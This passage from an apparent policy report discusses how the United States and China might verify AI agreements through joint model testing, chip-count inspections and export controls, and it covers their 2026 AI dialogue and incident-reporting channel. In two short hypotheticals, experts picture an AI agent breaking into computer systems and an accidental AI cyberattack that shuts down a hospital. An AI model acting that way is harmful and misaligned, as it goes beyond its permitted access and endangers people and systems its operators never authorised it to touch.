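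With separate institutes, a developer could pass in one bloc and fail in the other without changing anything. The two governments might also want different tests. Each would probably worry more about hacking by the other's models than by its own, and neither would want to reveal which of its networks a model could break into.

American and Chinese institutes could start modestly by testing the same open model separately, then exchanging transcripts and scoring code. They would learn whether their results could agree at all. Other states that set up their own institutes could take part on the same terms. Tests of closed models would still need an agreement, and a state outside it could decline to submit any models.

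### Who gains from being checked

The same percentage error in a count leaves more chips unaccounted for when the stock is larger. If the American and Chinese shares of 72% and 10% apply to Epoch's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 14.5 million and China about 2 million. An error of 1% is 145,000 chips for the United States and 20,000 for China. Those 145,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days, while the 20,000 would take nearly five months. Chinese inspectors in the United States would therefore need a much more accurate count than American inspectors in China to get the same assurance, although American data centres are also much better documented.

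China would also have more to fear from an open withdrawal. If the agreement collapsed and each country put a tenth of its chips into a run of 10^27 FLOP, the United States would finish in about 20 days and China in nearly five months. China might therefore ask for limits on the number of chips as well as on training runs. Meeting that demand would require the United States to give up or idle much more hardware than China.

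American officials have their own reasons to hesitate. A ceiling on training runs would reduce the advantage of having more chips, and inspections would bring Chinese personnel close to the more valuable secrets. At a panel reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the American lead complicates talks because China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

The trade could still suit both countries. China would get some protection against an American breakout that it could not match, and the United States would get access to Chinese factories that American suppliers cannot see into. That access matters little while Huawei produces little, but it will matter more as Chinese output grows. The United States may therefore become more interested in inspections later, when China needs American chips less and has less reason to allow inspectors in.

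### Do export controls help or hurt verification?

Supporters see export controls as leverage. Avellar and Grunewald call them indispensable for shaping frontier AI and say the methods for enforcing them could later help monitor an international agreement. Strict controls also appeal to supporters because they might make an agreement unnecessary. If China could not get enough chips to compete, the United States could set safety rules for its own companies without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

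The opposite argument is that export controls push China to build a supply chain that outsiders can't track. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* presents the industry's version of this view. Trump made a similar point in November, saying of the Chinese, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

IFP rejects that reasoning. It argues that Chinese companies can't make AI chips at scale because American and allied controls keep advanced manufacturing equipment from them, not because they lack customers. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out. On this account, selling more American chips would give China more computing power without slowing its own chip industry much.

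Huawei's output remains tiny beside Nvidia's after four years of controls, which supports IFP's position on volume. But a verifier also has to account for small quantities, because a few thousand uncounted chips can matter under a low ceiling. Smuggled chips may already make up a third of China's computing power, and they are among the hardest to trace. If Nvidia had sold the same chips legally, with serial numbers and location checks, inspectors would at least have known where to start looking for them.

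Controls probably could not replace an agreement, because they can keep China behind the United States but do not keep it below a limit. With about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, China could use a tenth of its stock to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed ceilings, in a little over five months.

Controls on chipmaking machines seem more useful for verification than controls on the chips themselves. They keep the number of independent factories small, whereas a ban on chip sales sends buyers to smugglers or to Huawei. Strict limits on the machines, combined with monitored sales of finished chips, would probably leave the fewest chips uncounted. However, China would have to accept the monitoring, and it may prefer slower chips that nobody monitors. An offer to loosen controls could also become less valuable to China each year as its own production grows, so it makes most sense to trade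 that offer for factory inspections soon.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

The U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

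Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need laws or rules that make their own companies report such events, then an agreed threshold for passing reports on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

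On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He did not mention inspections, chip counts or any other way to check compliance.

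Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They promised "joint guardrails" and reached the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but no details of either have been published. Neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times reports a separate session of the new dialogue. The Straits Times reports that the two sides agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism, which is weaker than the agreement to establish it that Bessent described. The public results do not commit either country to verification.

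Chinese statements have been cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting names no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands.

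Chinese scholars speak more about managing the rivalry than about how the two sides could check each other. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition "cannot be easily changed" and that domestic politics should not hold relations hostage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said an important test is whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the dispute over chip restrictions apart from the trade truce but could escalate again if Washington went further. None of the three took a position on inspections in these remarks.

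An incident channel does not verify anything, since each government decides what to report. It could still create some of what verification needs, such as contacts between the governments' technical staff and rules requiring companies to tell their own governments when something goes wrong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
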